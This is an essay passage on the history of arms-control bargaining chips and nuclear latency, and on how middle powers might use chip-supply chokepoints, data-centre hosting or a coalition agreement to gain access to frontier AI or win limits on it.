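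At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI research to the laboratory for ten years. The two leaders came close to agreeing to abolish all their nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* records Reagan's last written offer, which was to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years while continuing the "research, development, and testing" it permitted. Gorbachev would not accept the offer because it did not restrict this work to laboratories.

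In a diary entry quoted by the journalist Christopher Klein, Reagan wrote that "the price was high but I wouldn't sell." Another RRCHNM page explains that he saw SDI as a way to protect people from nuclear war and believed Congress would not fund it under Gorbachev's limits. A ten-year restriction might therefore have ended the programme for good. Two days after the summit, White House staff were drafting talking points that called SDI "our best hope of a safer world," according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

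The two sides may have been closer than they seemed. Politburo notes from 30 October, cited by the National Security Archive, show that Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's wording on research. But the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan, and the US military opposed abolishing ballistic missiles because it wanted huge sums for conventional forces to replace them. The United States never traded SDI, and the Clinton administration ended it in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

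*The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip* (Cooper, 2025) argues that fear of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), together with new American missiles, helped bring Moscow back to arms talks in January 1985 and persuade it to accept the deep cuts of the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). Cooper, a former Pentagon arms-control official, wants the United States to use the same approach with Russia and China today. Two critics he cites, the former congressional analyst Amy Woolf and the Russian arms-control expert Pavel Podvig, give more weight to Gorbachev, who wanted to reform the Soviet economy and improve relations with Washington. Cooper replies that the talks resumed before Gorbachev took power and that the cost of the arms race may have helped bring him to power.

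Cooper's case is reasonable for the return to talks but weaker for the cuts. He explains that the most effective way to defeat a missile defence is to send more missiles at it, so a Soviet leader who expected SDI to work had a good reason to keep his missiles. Moscow also signed the INF Treaty and START without getting new limits on SDI, and the INF Treaty became possible only after Gorbachev stopped insisting on those limits.

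Cooper also counts two American missiles as bargaining chips that worked in START. The United States cut back production of the large MX, cancelled plans to put it on trains, and cancelled a smaller mobile missile called Midgetman. But the cancellations came in 1991 and 1992, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, and the collapse would probably have ended both projects without a treaty.

### Why some chips were traded

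The programmes that the United States gave up had weak support at home, and the other side could see whether it had stopped.

| Programme | Support at home | Could the other side check a limit from a distance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Weak by 1921 | Yes | Mostly traded |
| Safeguard | Senate evenly split; builders doubtful | Yes, because the radars were large | Mostly traded |
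| MIRVs | Strong in the White House and the military | Only before testing ended | Kept |
| Cruise missiles | Strong | No | Mostly kept |
| SDI | Strong, especially from Reagan | Partly | Kept |

Opposition in Congress was not enough by itself to limit a weapons programme. In 1970 the Senate voted 72–6 for a resolution calling on both superpowers to suspend deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons, but the administration deployed MIRVs anyway. With Safeguard, by contrast, senators repeatedly came close to cutting off funding and later refused to pay for most of the sites Nixon wanted.

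The United States was also reluctant to trade away a lead. It was ahead in MIRVs, cruise missiles and the technology for SDI, so it would have given up more than the Soviet Union in a mutual halt, at least in the short term. With missile defences, by contrast, both sides had a programme to stop. The battleships are an exception. The United States could probably have outbuilt every other country, but Congress did not want to pay for that lead.

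A programme with weak support is easier to trade away, but rivals may expect it to be cancelled even without a deal. Safeguard survived each vote, which gave Moscow a reason to negotiate, but the margins were narrow enough that Nixon also had a reason to settle. A coalition building frontier AI would similarly need its parliaments to be willing to keep paying for the programme but also willing to give it up.

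The history of MIRVs suggests that a government building AI capability as a bargaining chip would also need to act early. Outsiders may be able to detect the data centre and electricity that a large training run needs, but the finished model is a set of files that its owners can copy, and nobody could easily confirm that they had deleted every copy.

### The problem of hindsight

Anyone who knows how a handful of cases ended can easily find a pattern in them. Cooper's cases, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and START, all support his argument, but a critic could just as easily choose MIRVs and cruise missiles as counterexamples. The label "bargaining chip" is also unreliable. The 1916 battleships look like one only because Hughes traded them, and Nixon had an obvious reason to call Safeguard one after he had traded it away.

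The tally in The Christian Science Monitor avoids some of this, because it covers nearly all the strategic weapons of one decade and finds only one that the United States traded. But it relies on a participant's memory and appeared in an article written to oppose the MX. It is decent evidence that American bargaining chips usually became permanent during the SALT years, and much weaker evidence about other countries or periods.

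Defenders of bargaining chips can reply that one success may justify several failures. Without Safeguard, they argue, there would have been no ABM Treaty. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected Johnson's proposal to limit missile defences. The United States then went ahead with its own defences and with MIRVs, and within five years the Soviet Union had signed the treaty. Cooper points out that this success cannot be attributed to Gorbachev. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, the deputy defence secretary, Kenneth Rush, called the system a "catalyst" for the agreements after visiting the North Dakota site in 1972, and said that the Russians had been the side more concerned about defences.

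The argument is plausible, but other things had changed since 1967. Kieninger writes that Kosygin had no authority to negotiate then and that Soviet leaders wanted to match the American missile force before they discussed limits. By 1970 they had nearly matched it, and they seem to have been losing enthusiasm for their own defences. In June 1968, Kosygin told Johnson that he was ready to discuss the subject. This was nine months after the Americans announced Sentinel but nine months before they announced Safeguard, so the prospect of some American defence may have mattered more than the system Nixon fought for.

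Safeguard also made the treaty less ambitious. In July 1971 the head of the Soviet delegation, Vladimir Semenov, asked about banning missile defences completely. Smith wanted to propose a ban at once, but Nixon refused because he wanted to keep Safeguard.

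## Weaker states that traded on nuclear programmes

When the United States bargained with battleships and missile defences, it was at least as strong as the other parties, but a middle-power AI coalition would be the weaker side. Its closest precedents are states that had no nuclear weapons but might have built them, and that asked a superpower for something in return for not doing so.

In *Atomic Leverage*, the political scientist Tristan Volpe (2017) argues that a state bargaining with its nuclear programme has the most leverage when it has only just become able to make fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. Its threat to build a bomb is hard to believe before that point, and its promise not to build one is hard to believe well after it. In his later book, *Leveraging Latency*, Volpe (2023) concludes from the cases of Japan, West Germany, North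 Korea and Iran that getting closer to a bomb seldom brings more bargaining power.

### The sweet spot

Fissile material matters because making it is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. A state can enrich uranium, usually in centrifuges, or run a reactor and extract plutonium from the used fuel (reprocessing). *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe, 2015), the dissertation behind the later work, notes that even with foreign help, Japan needed eight years to get its first centrifuge plant running. Iran needed 17 because suppliers had tightened their export controls by then.

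A half-built programme can also be a better tool of compellence than a finished arsenal. A nuclear-armed state that makes a demand has to threaten to use its weapons, and few people believe it would start a nuclear war over anything but a vital interest. A state that is still building its programme can carry out its threat just by continuing to build, which leaves the other side with what Volpe calls the "last clear chance" to avoid the result.

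As a nuclear programme advances, the other side asks for more proof of restraint, because a state that could make a bomb in weeks might finish one before anyone could respond. The programme also becomes harder to give up at home. Engineers learn from each stage, the supporting plants make further investment more worthwhile, and officers start to expect a weapon. Even a leader who sincerely wants a deal may be unable to impose it on the people who run the programme.

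The invented example of a superpower weighing an AI coalition's offer can show how these effects pull against each other. There, p was the chance that the programme would succeed and q the chance that the coalition would really stop. The superpower accepts if

25q + 40p > 55

so progress that adds 0.1 to p helps the coalition only if it takes less than 0.16 off q. In these terms, Volpe's claim is that early progress mostly raises p and later progress mostly lowers q.

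He lists several ways to make the promise more believable. A state can accept inspections and limits that lengthen the time it would need to make a bomb. It can leave its plants above ground where an enemy could bomb them, or rely on foreign suppliers who could cut it off. It can find a third country willing to punish it for cheating, or give powerful groups at home a stake in the deal. If an AI coalition ran on American chips, Washington could already cut off its supply, which would make the coalition's promise to stop easier to believe.

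AI becomes outdated faster than nuclear technology. Nuclear weapons stay valuable for decades, which Volpe thinks encourages governments to keep investing in them. An AI coalition that stopped investing would soon lose most of its advantage. That would make its promise more believable but leave it with little to fall back on if the superpowers broke theirs.

Volpe sorts selected episodes by how close the state was to a bomb and how strong a promise it offered.

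| | Strong promise | Weak promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Newly able to make fissile material** | Usually a deal: Italy in the 1960s, West Germany 1969, Japan 1972, North Korea 1994, Libya 2003 | Stalemate: Japan 1964, North Korea 1993, Iran 2005 |
| **Able to make a bomb quickly** | A deal, but at a high price to the builder: Iran 2013 | Sanctions and resistance: North Korea 2006, Iran 2009 |

### West Germany and Japan

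In November 1969, West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons. It had started enriching uranium that year, and a pilot reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe followed in 1971. According to Volpe, it published a list of concessions it wanted from Moscow in exchange for signing, and got some minor ones from Washington.

West Germany's nuclear potential probably improved the terms it got for joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it is hard to show that it forced anyone to make concessions. Some of what West Germany wanted was already in the treaty. The Americans had helped to word the text so that Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, could go on inspecting its members' plants, and they had assured their allies that American warheads could stay in West Germany. In August 1970 the Soviet Union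 and West Germany signed a treaty renouncing force against each other, but Willy Brandt, who became chancellor in October 1969, wanted better relations with the East anyway and had signed the NPT within weeks of taking office. West Germany had also promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and it depended on American troops.

Japan asked for something much larger, the return of Okinawa, which the United States had governed since the Second World War. By the mid-1960s Japan had a reactor of its own design, and its scientists had separated plutonium in experiments. Prime Minister Satō Eisaku hinted in private that Japan's nuclear future depended on how the United States treated the islands. He did not say so in public, to avoid damaging the alliance.

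Volpe counts 1964 as a stalemate because Japan had not yet offered a convincing promise. In 1967 Satō declared that Japan would not make or possess nuclear weapons or allow them into the country. President Nixon agreed in November 1969 to give Okinawa back, Japan signed the NPT three months later, and the United States handed Okinawa over in May 1972.

The United States had other reasons to return the islands. Okinawans were protesting against American rule, and Washington feared for its bases there and for its security treaty with Japan, which either country could end from 1970. It kept the bases after the handover. Satō's hints may have helped, but Washington might well have made the same decision without them.

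Both promises have lasted for more than half a century. Japan later built far more nuclear latency than it had in 1972, and Volpe thinks its strong earlier promise made this possible. Each country was also bargaining with an ally. He argues that allies trust each other enough for one side to deliver its side of the deal all at once, while adversaries have to exchange small concessions step by step. An AI coalition would be bargaining with Washington and Beijing together, so it would need a deal that suited both an ally and an adversary.

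### North Korea's plutonium freeze

North Korea started its reactor at Yongbyon in 1986 and had a large reprocessing plant nearly ready by 1991. In March 1993 it announced it would leave the NPT, and later that year it offered to give up its weapons programme in exchange for economic and political concessions. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon in the summer of 1994, but a visit by former president Jimmy Carter reopened the talks.

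Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. An international consortium would build the reactors. The two governments also agreed to move towards normal relations.

The 1994 deal with North Korea is one of Volpe's main examples of success, but it fits his theory imperfectly. American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, which by his measure would put it past the sweet spot for bargaining. Its technology also changed little between the 1993 stalemate and the 1994 deal. The main change was in what each government was willing to offer, after a crisis that had brought them close to war.

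The freeze held for eight years. The consortium fell far behind on the reactors, and North Korea secretly bought equipment to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. American officials confronted it about this in October 2002 and then stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, declared in January 2003 that it had left the NPT, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

In 2007 American negotiators offered North Korea rewards in stages for disabling Yongbyon. The North Koreans took some of the first steps and then lost interest. A former senior American official told Volpe they seemed to have decided that "the juice was not worth the squeeze." Volpe concludes that by the end of that year the programme's main purpose was to deter an American attack.

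The United States still benefited from what it spent, since North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon during the freeze. But neither of the reactors promised to North Korea was finished, and North Korea could restart its frozen reactor and plant within months. An AI coalition that paused its work but kept its data centres and staff would be offering a similar freeze.

### Libya's surrender

Libya had much less to trade. It bought a complete centrifuge plant on the black market in the late 1990s and first ran a small group of centrifuges successfully in October 2000. By April 2002 it had assembled three groups, but then took them apart and packed them into boxes.

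In 2003 Libyan officials approached Britain and the United States, hoping to end economic sanctions and avoid an invasion like the one Iraq was about to suffer. At first they offered only their chemical weapons and missiles, and Volpe thinks they may not have expected to have to include the nuclear programme. That December Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, announced that he would give up all three. Inspectors and American aircraft removed the nuclear equipment within months, and by 2006 the United States had lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations.

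Volpe puts the Libyan deal in the "sweet spot", but a programme whose equipment was still in boxes can't have threatened Washington very much. Libya faced at least as much coercion as it exerted. It traded its programme for an end to its isolation, a more modest achievement than forcing a superpower to make a concession.

In March 2011, NATO countries began bombing Gaddafi's forces, which had attacked an uprising. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already said that the 2003 bargain was a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Governments have cited the case ever since as a reason to keep a nuclear programme.

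Libya's experience is not clear evidence against giving up a nuclear programme. Libya was probably many years from a bomb in 2003, and its deal contained no promise to protect Gaddafi from his own people. He also got several years of trade and recognition. But if he had kept the programme and completed a bomb, NATO would surely have been more reluctant to bomb him. Once a state has handed over its equipment, it can no longer use the programme to make the other side keep providing benefits.

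### Iran's limits and what followed

Iran had a much more advanced programme when it reached its deal. By 2015 it had about 19,000 centrifuges, and the American government estimated that it could make enough uranium for a bomb in two or three months. Volpe finished his dissertation that summer, as the negotiations were ending. He expected that a state so close to a bomb could still get a deal, but only by making large concessions upfront in return for modest rewards.

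The July 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a fairly good example of such a trade. Iran shipped out almost all its enriched uranium, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, limited enrichment to 3.67% (a bomb usually needs about 90%), and accepted close inspection. These limits extended the time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb to about a year. In return, the United States, the EU and the UN lifted their nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016.

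President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored American sanctions in May 2018, while inspectors were still finding that Iran was complying. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. From 2021 it enriched uranium to 60%.

Volpe's theory deals mostly with whether the weaker state will keep its word, but in this case the stronger state withdrew. He did warn that Washington would have to keep delivering the benefits or give its partner an excuse to cheat, but that was advice to the United States, and Iran could not enforce it. Iran's only remedy was to rebuild the programme, which took years and made an attack more likely.

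Iran and the United States began new talks in April 2025. On 13 June Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites, and the United States bombed the main nuclear facilities nine days later. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). The UN restored its sanctions that September. Another round of talks opened in February 2026, and three weeks later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The nuclear programme was only one of several reasons American officials gave for the war.

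An interim agreement with Iran in June 2026 collapsed within weeks. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) reports that Iran still has 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for up to 11 weapons if enriched further. Most of the stockpile is probably underground at Isfahan. Iran had long refused to discuss the programme until it received sanctions relief and its frozen money, while Washington wanted nuclear concessions first. In early November, Iranian officials were reviewing a proposal from mediators.

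The secretary of Iran's security council has since repeated that the uranium will not leave the country under any deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. On 1 December Trump told reporters that "we don't think we need an agreement any longer" (Xiong, 2026, *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*). A few days later, according to the Russian state news site Vesti, he told Fox News that Iran wanted a deal and that he would strike again unless it was long-term (Попов, 2026, *Трамп назвал условие возобновления ударов по Ирану*).

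Iran has more bomb material than it had in 2015 and has received much less in return. This supports Volpe's view that leverage falls as a programme advances, although the change of government in Washington mattered at least as much.

### The risk of attack

Volpe thinks a programme is most exposed before it can make fissile material, because an attack at that stage sets it back furthest. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, both at that stage. But an early strike does not always stop a programme. Iraq responded by expanding its work in secret, and by 1987 its scientists could make small amounts of usable material.

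Iran is a difficult case for this argument, since it was well past that stage when Israel and the United States attacked. An early strike is more likely to succeed, but the other side has a stronger reason to strike when a bomb seems close. For years, it was obvious that Iran was making progress but had no finished weapon. North Korea was once in the same position and has not suffered a comparable attack since it tested a bomb. Governments that compare the two may well conclude that stopping halfway is the most dangerous choice, and build-to-bargain requires a state to stop halfway.

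The strikes have also damaged verification. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the American president is threatening its nuclear sites. Iran has also told the IAEA that it fears misuse of information on its programme, after the United States offered up to $20 million for such information. Inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the strikes began in June 2025, and they have yet to see it. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November 2026.

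This makes Volpe's advice that a state should leave its plants exposed look worse. Exposed plants reassure the other side because it could attack them if the state cheated, but it could also attack a state that hadn't cheated. An AI coalition that published the location, power supply and chip count of every data centre would run the same risk, at least of sabotage.

South Korea is a more relevant warning for American allies than an air strike, since an American strike on a European data centre is close to unthinkable. In the early 1970s, South Korea feared that American troops would leave and tried to buy a reactor and a reprocessing plant from France. American officials found out before South Korea had either, and threatened to end the whole security relationship. South Korea cancelled the reprocessing contract. Most middle powers that might join an AI programme also depend on American protection,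 and they would be making their threat at a similarly early stage.

### Did these programmes compel anything?

Even if every date in these cases is right, the programmes may not have produced the concessions. Volpe accepts that the method often fails. In *Atomic Leverage* he writes that the threat was sometimes too weak to move Washington and sometimes provoked a damaging backlash. But he argues that the method sometimes works, and tries to explain why it succeeds in some cases and fails in others.

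His evidence supports that limited claim better than it supports a precise sweet spot. He studies states that openly linked their programmes to a demand, and leaves out others, such as Iraq, Argentina and Brazil, that came close to a bomb without making that link. This selection is sensible for studying how such bargaining works, but it can't show how often a programme benefits its owner. There are also few cases, and it is hard to judge how strong a promise was without knowing whether the other side accepted it. If a promise is judged strong because a deal followed, the theory will seem to predict the deal.

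Pakistan shows another way a concession can mislead. In June 1979, American officials thought it might stop short of building a weapon if it were offered enough in return. Pakistan asked the Carter and Reagan administrations for more military aid in exchange for restraint, and it got a great deal of aid. But the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help against the invasion regardless of its enrichment programme. Pakistan kept the programme, and by 1985 it was making weapons-grade uranium in quantity.

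These programmes also differ from build-to-bargain in their motive. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, accepts that countries do not make such expensive investments "simply to accumulate negotiating chips." Japan wanted nuclear energy, and North Korea probably wanted a bomb. Each then used its programme to bargain. These cases are therefore weak evidence on whether a government could start a programme in order to trade it away and be believed.

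### What the weaker states wanted

Nearly all the demands were for things the stronger state could hand over while keeping its own arsenal.

| State | What it gained | What happened to the deal |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Minor terms around the NPT | Still in force |
| Japan | Okinawa | Still in force |
| North Korea | Fuel oil, and reactors that nobody finished | Collapsed after eight years |
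| Libya | Trade and diplomatic relations | Libya disarmed; NATO attacked in 2011 |
| Iran | Sanctions relief | The United States left after less than three years |

The United States could provide any of these concessions without asking a rival to do the same. The fuel oil for North Korea cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and the United States could stop the shipments if North Korea cheated. Limits on American frontier AI would cost far more and would be worth accepting only if China accepted them too. A threat large enough to win fuel oil or sanctions relief may therefore be much too small to win such limits.

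The weaker states occasionally obtained some restraint. The United States suspended a large annual military exercise with South Korea while negotiating with the North, and promised not to threaten North Korea with nuclear weapons. Both steps were easy to reverse.

The NPT is the closest any group of weaker states has come to the bargain that an AI coalition would want. During the negotiations in the 1960s, countries without nuclear weapons insisted that the superpowers accept obligations too. The result was Article VI, which commits every member to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. It sets no numerical targets and no deadline. The world's nuclear stockpile grew from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986. Any member that objected could have left the treaty at three months' notice, but only North Korea has ever announced its withdrawal.

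## Bargaining with chip supplies and data-centre sites instead

North Korea and Libya had to acquire nuclear technology before they could bargain with it. Several middle powers already make things that American and Chinese AI developers need, and could threaten to withhold these supplies without spending $500 billion on a frontier model. The case for a shared programme therefore depends partly on what leverage it would add.

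### Machines, materials and memory

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML has 79% of the lithography market, according to *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced kind. American officials began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to revoke ASML's licences to sell EUV machines to China, according to IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*.

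China still cannot buy them. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that the ban would put Chinese chipmaking 10 to 15 years behind, according to TrendForce's *U.S. EUV Export Ban* (2024). This is powerful leverage, but the Netherlands has already used it against China, at Washington's request and without getting any limits on AI in return. Its remaining leverage is over older machines and repairs.

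If ASML stopped selling new machines to everyone, the effect would be slow because factories would keep using the ones they have. Stopping repairs would work faster. A Dutch ban on servicing could leave ASML's advanced machines in China inoperable by the following year, according to the forum thread *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*. Bits&Chips (2024) reported that the Netherlands and Japan had both held off on such a ban despite diplomatic pressure.

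Tom's Hardware estimates that losing its Chinese sales would cost ASML a quarter of its revenue and encourage China to develop its own machines. An embargo aimed at American AI would probably cost ASML more, because it would have to include the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips. Washington could also retaliate through its export rules, which, according to Brookings, cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. ECFR thinks the EU might struggle to agree to use ASML as leverage at all, since the Netherlands would bear the cost.

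South Korea's leverage is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and Micron, an American company, is the only other large supplier. Nobody can finish an AI chip without this memory, so an embargo would probably cut AI chip deliveries within months, as stocks ran out. It would also damage South Korea's largest export industry and anger the United States, whose troops help defend the country.

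Japan supplies chipmaking machines and specialised chemicals, such as the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. A shortage of these chemicals could affect chipmakers within months, but they may find substitutes. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking materials bound for South Korea. Korean companies found other sources and kept producing, and some Japanese suppliers lost business.

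None of these embargoes would switch off chips that are already running. Companies replace AI chips and servers every three to six years, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). So American developers would keep most of their compute for some time, but they would struggle to add more.

*The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj's reply to Leicht's plan for a frontier project, argues that ASML has given Europe almost no leverage in practice and has invited more American pressure, because Washington can escalate over security, finance and trade. ECFR points out that the EU's response was muted when the Biden administration restricted exports of AI chips to 18 member states in January 2025.

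guywj's answer is to pool the chokepoints of many countries and use them to demand access to American models. Washington might still pick off members one by one, but it might do the same to a frontier project, and the cheaper coalition would lose far less if it broke up. If it held together, its members could build a model later.

### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

Most plans for using this leverage seek access to AI, but *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues, proposes seeking limits on it instead. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The paper argues that without such limits, a country unable to compete in the race can only ally itself with a superpower and hope that the superpower respects its sovereignty after winning.

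Members of the agreement would accept verified limits on their own AI research. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a country outside the agreement pursued increasingly dangerous research, members would escalate from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

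The agreement would set red lines in advance, each with a penalty that members would impose together. Acting together would make the penalty more predictable for the target and spread any retaliation among the members.

It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The EU states, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea easily meet the first condition, but they have only about 9% of the world's people. They would need India or several other populous countries to join.

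Unlike a frontier programme, the plan would help the superpowers trust each other. It would let both join the same verification system and would punish whichever one cheated. Amadori, Alfour and colleagues hope that as membership grows, each superpower will see that it could badly weaken the other by joining first.

A critic on LessWrong objected that if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive lead. Amadori called this reasonable and said it was why the plan included self-defence. He added that economic measures might at least slow the superpowers down while middle powers strengthened their military deterrence.

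The critic also pointed out that Washington could pressure members individually and make leaving early attractive. Amadori conceded that the first version of the plan had not dealt with this. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but thought that members would above all have to believe in the danger. He argued that a government expecting an American superintelligence to dismantle its state would be hard to tempt away.

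Heavy penalties would discourage countries from leaving, but also from joining. Conviction would be a better way to keep them in, although few governments have shown it so far. The military part of the plan is weaker still. Most of the likely members depend on American protection, and only Britain and France among them have nuclear weapons, so a threat to attack American data centres would not be credible. The agreement would have to succeed through trade measures, while the superpowers still cared more about trade than about winning the AI race.

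### Trading chips for access

In a plan for Forethought, Tom Davidson starts from the same fear of American dominance, but proposes that allies help the United States in return for a share of the benefits. He thinks an American company will probably develop superintelligence, after which the United States might produce 99% of the world's output. But the United States can't be sure of beating China, and it needs its allies' chips and support. He therefore argues that the allies should insist on buying frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

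If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China and use Chinese AI instead. Davidson admits this is well outside what governments would currently consider. Chinese models might be an adequate substitute for many purposes. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, they reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Anthropic's more capable Mythos 5 soon. But a coalition that wanted limits on AI could hardly make this threat, because carrying it out would give China the chipmaking machines it has been unable to buy.

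Even if Washington agreed, it might break the deal after developing superintelligence, when it no longer needed its allies. This is Fearon's commitment problem, with the United States as the rising state. Davidson suggests that allies could eventually demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. Kill switches would make the American promise more believable, but it is hard to imagine an American government accepting them.

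Davidson advises middle powers against developing frontier AI themselves, and thinks access to it might be enough to keep them economically important. AI creates value only in combination with factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. Competition between AI companies may also keep prices down.

If this failed and the United States seemed likely to dominate everyone, middle powers would demand a pause in AI development. Davidson thinks Washington might refuse if it saw little risk of losing control of AI, and a pause would only delay superintelligence. Middle powers would therefore also demand that any superintelligence refuse to help a government crush other countries. Outsiders would find this very hard to verify, because they would need to know that nobody could retrain or replace the system. Davidson urges middle powers to start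 early, since their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

### Hosting data centres

Countries without a chokepoint may still have land and electricity. In a compute-for-access deal, a country hosts data centres for an American AI company, which guarantees that any model on sale in the United States will also be on sale in the host country. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht called this the best general option for securing access. He thinks a country that could offer about a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years could probably get such a guarantee.

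Leicht favours making these deals with companies because agreements with Washington tend to get mixed up with other disputes. For example, American negotiators brought food safety standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain. A company with expensive data centres abroad would also have a reason to lobby Washington to exempt the host country from any restrictions.

Many middle powers may build data centres too slowly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to operation in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. In their financial model, a one-year delay reduces the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt American data centre, roughly $10 billion, by about $550 million, which is a bigger loss than doubling its electricity price would cause. Finland and Canada do much better than Germany and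 rank just behind the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

Leicht said in June 2026 that no deal yet included guaranteed access. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, a 2025 agreement lets the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, and the state-backed company G42 keeps 20% of them. Leicht thinks the Emirates had to work so hard to get the chips that they could not ask for more.

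Countries that host data centres may even have to make concessions of their own. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that foreign sites create security risks for the United States that commercial decisions overlook. Transformer reports that Washington may require on-site reviews and security commitments from host governments before it lets them have chips.

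A guarantee of equal access would not have helped in June 2026, when American customers lost Fable 5 too. The Commerce Department kept its power to withdraw access after the models became available again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Hosting data centres would be even less useful for obtaining limits on AI. A government could threaten to cut off their power, but companies would avoid building in a country that did this. Companies that had paid for foreign data centres would also have a financial reason to lobby against limits on using them.

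### The coercion shield

Leicht would use the chokepoints to protect a frontier project. If Washington blocked chip sales to the project, the coalition would withhold lithography machines and raw materials, as well as memory if East Asian countries had joined. He calls this a "coercion shield" and thinks it would work better than earlier European threats over ASML, because the whole coalition would take part and the threat would also be aimed at Nvidia, which depends on these supplies, wants more customers and has influence in Washington.

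The demand would also be modest, since Washington would only have to keep allowing chip sales to a project it probably expected to fail. In Schelling's terms, this is deterrence, whereas using the same supplies to obtain limits on American AI would be compellence and would take much more pressure.

Leicht acknowledges that the shield would tie up some of the coalition's best leverage, which it then couldn't use to secure access or play the United States and China against each other. The coalition couldn't use that leverage to win limits either. Suppose it threatened an embargo unless Washington both kept selling it chips and accepted limits on American AI. Washington could refuse the limits and continue the sales. If the coalition then imposed the embargo, it would probably lose its chips and therefore its project. If it backed down, Washington would be less likely to believe the next threat.

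A frontier developer needs more chips for each new generation of models, so the coalition would have to keep the shield in place as long as those chips came from the United States. It therefore could not count on reusing the threat once a shipment had arrived, even though a threat that works does not have to be carried out.

Chokepoints also make it easier to give a credible assurance. A coalition could keep its side of a bargain by resuming deliveries, which its customers could see for themselves, whereas a coalition that stopped a frontier programme would have to prove that it had no hidden copy of the model. The disadvantage of an embargo is that it hurts the coalition imposing it from the first day.

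A programme could add some leverage against China, which has already lost access to EUV machines, and give the coalition a threat it could carry out without hurting its own exporters. But as long as the programme needed American chips, it would probably use up more leverage than it created.

### Leicht's case against seeking leverage

In January 2026, before publishing his frontier plan, Leicht argued in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that AI safety advocates should stop trying to use middle powers to influence how the United States and China develop AI. He thought this was unlikely to work because the EU had repeatedly delayed enforcing its AI Act, and an American company that found European rules too burdensome could ask Washington for help. He praised the plan to prevent superintelligence for its honesty about what such influence would take, but called it "an all-in strategy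 with no off-ramps" that offered members great rewards for defecting.

Leicht also thought these efforts did harm. In middle powers, advocates seemed to want their country to use its scarce leverage for a global cause, which made governments less likely to listen to them on anything else. He complained that many advocates had been reluctant to support European data centres and frontier models because these might add another competitor to the race. In the United States, opponents could portray AI safety as a foreign attempt to regulate American companies. He wanted advocates to help middle powers defend themselves against the misuse of AI and cope with its economic effects.

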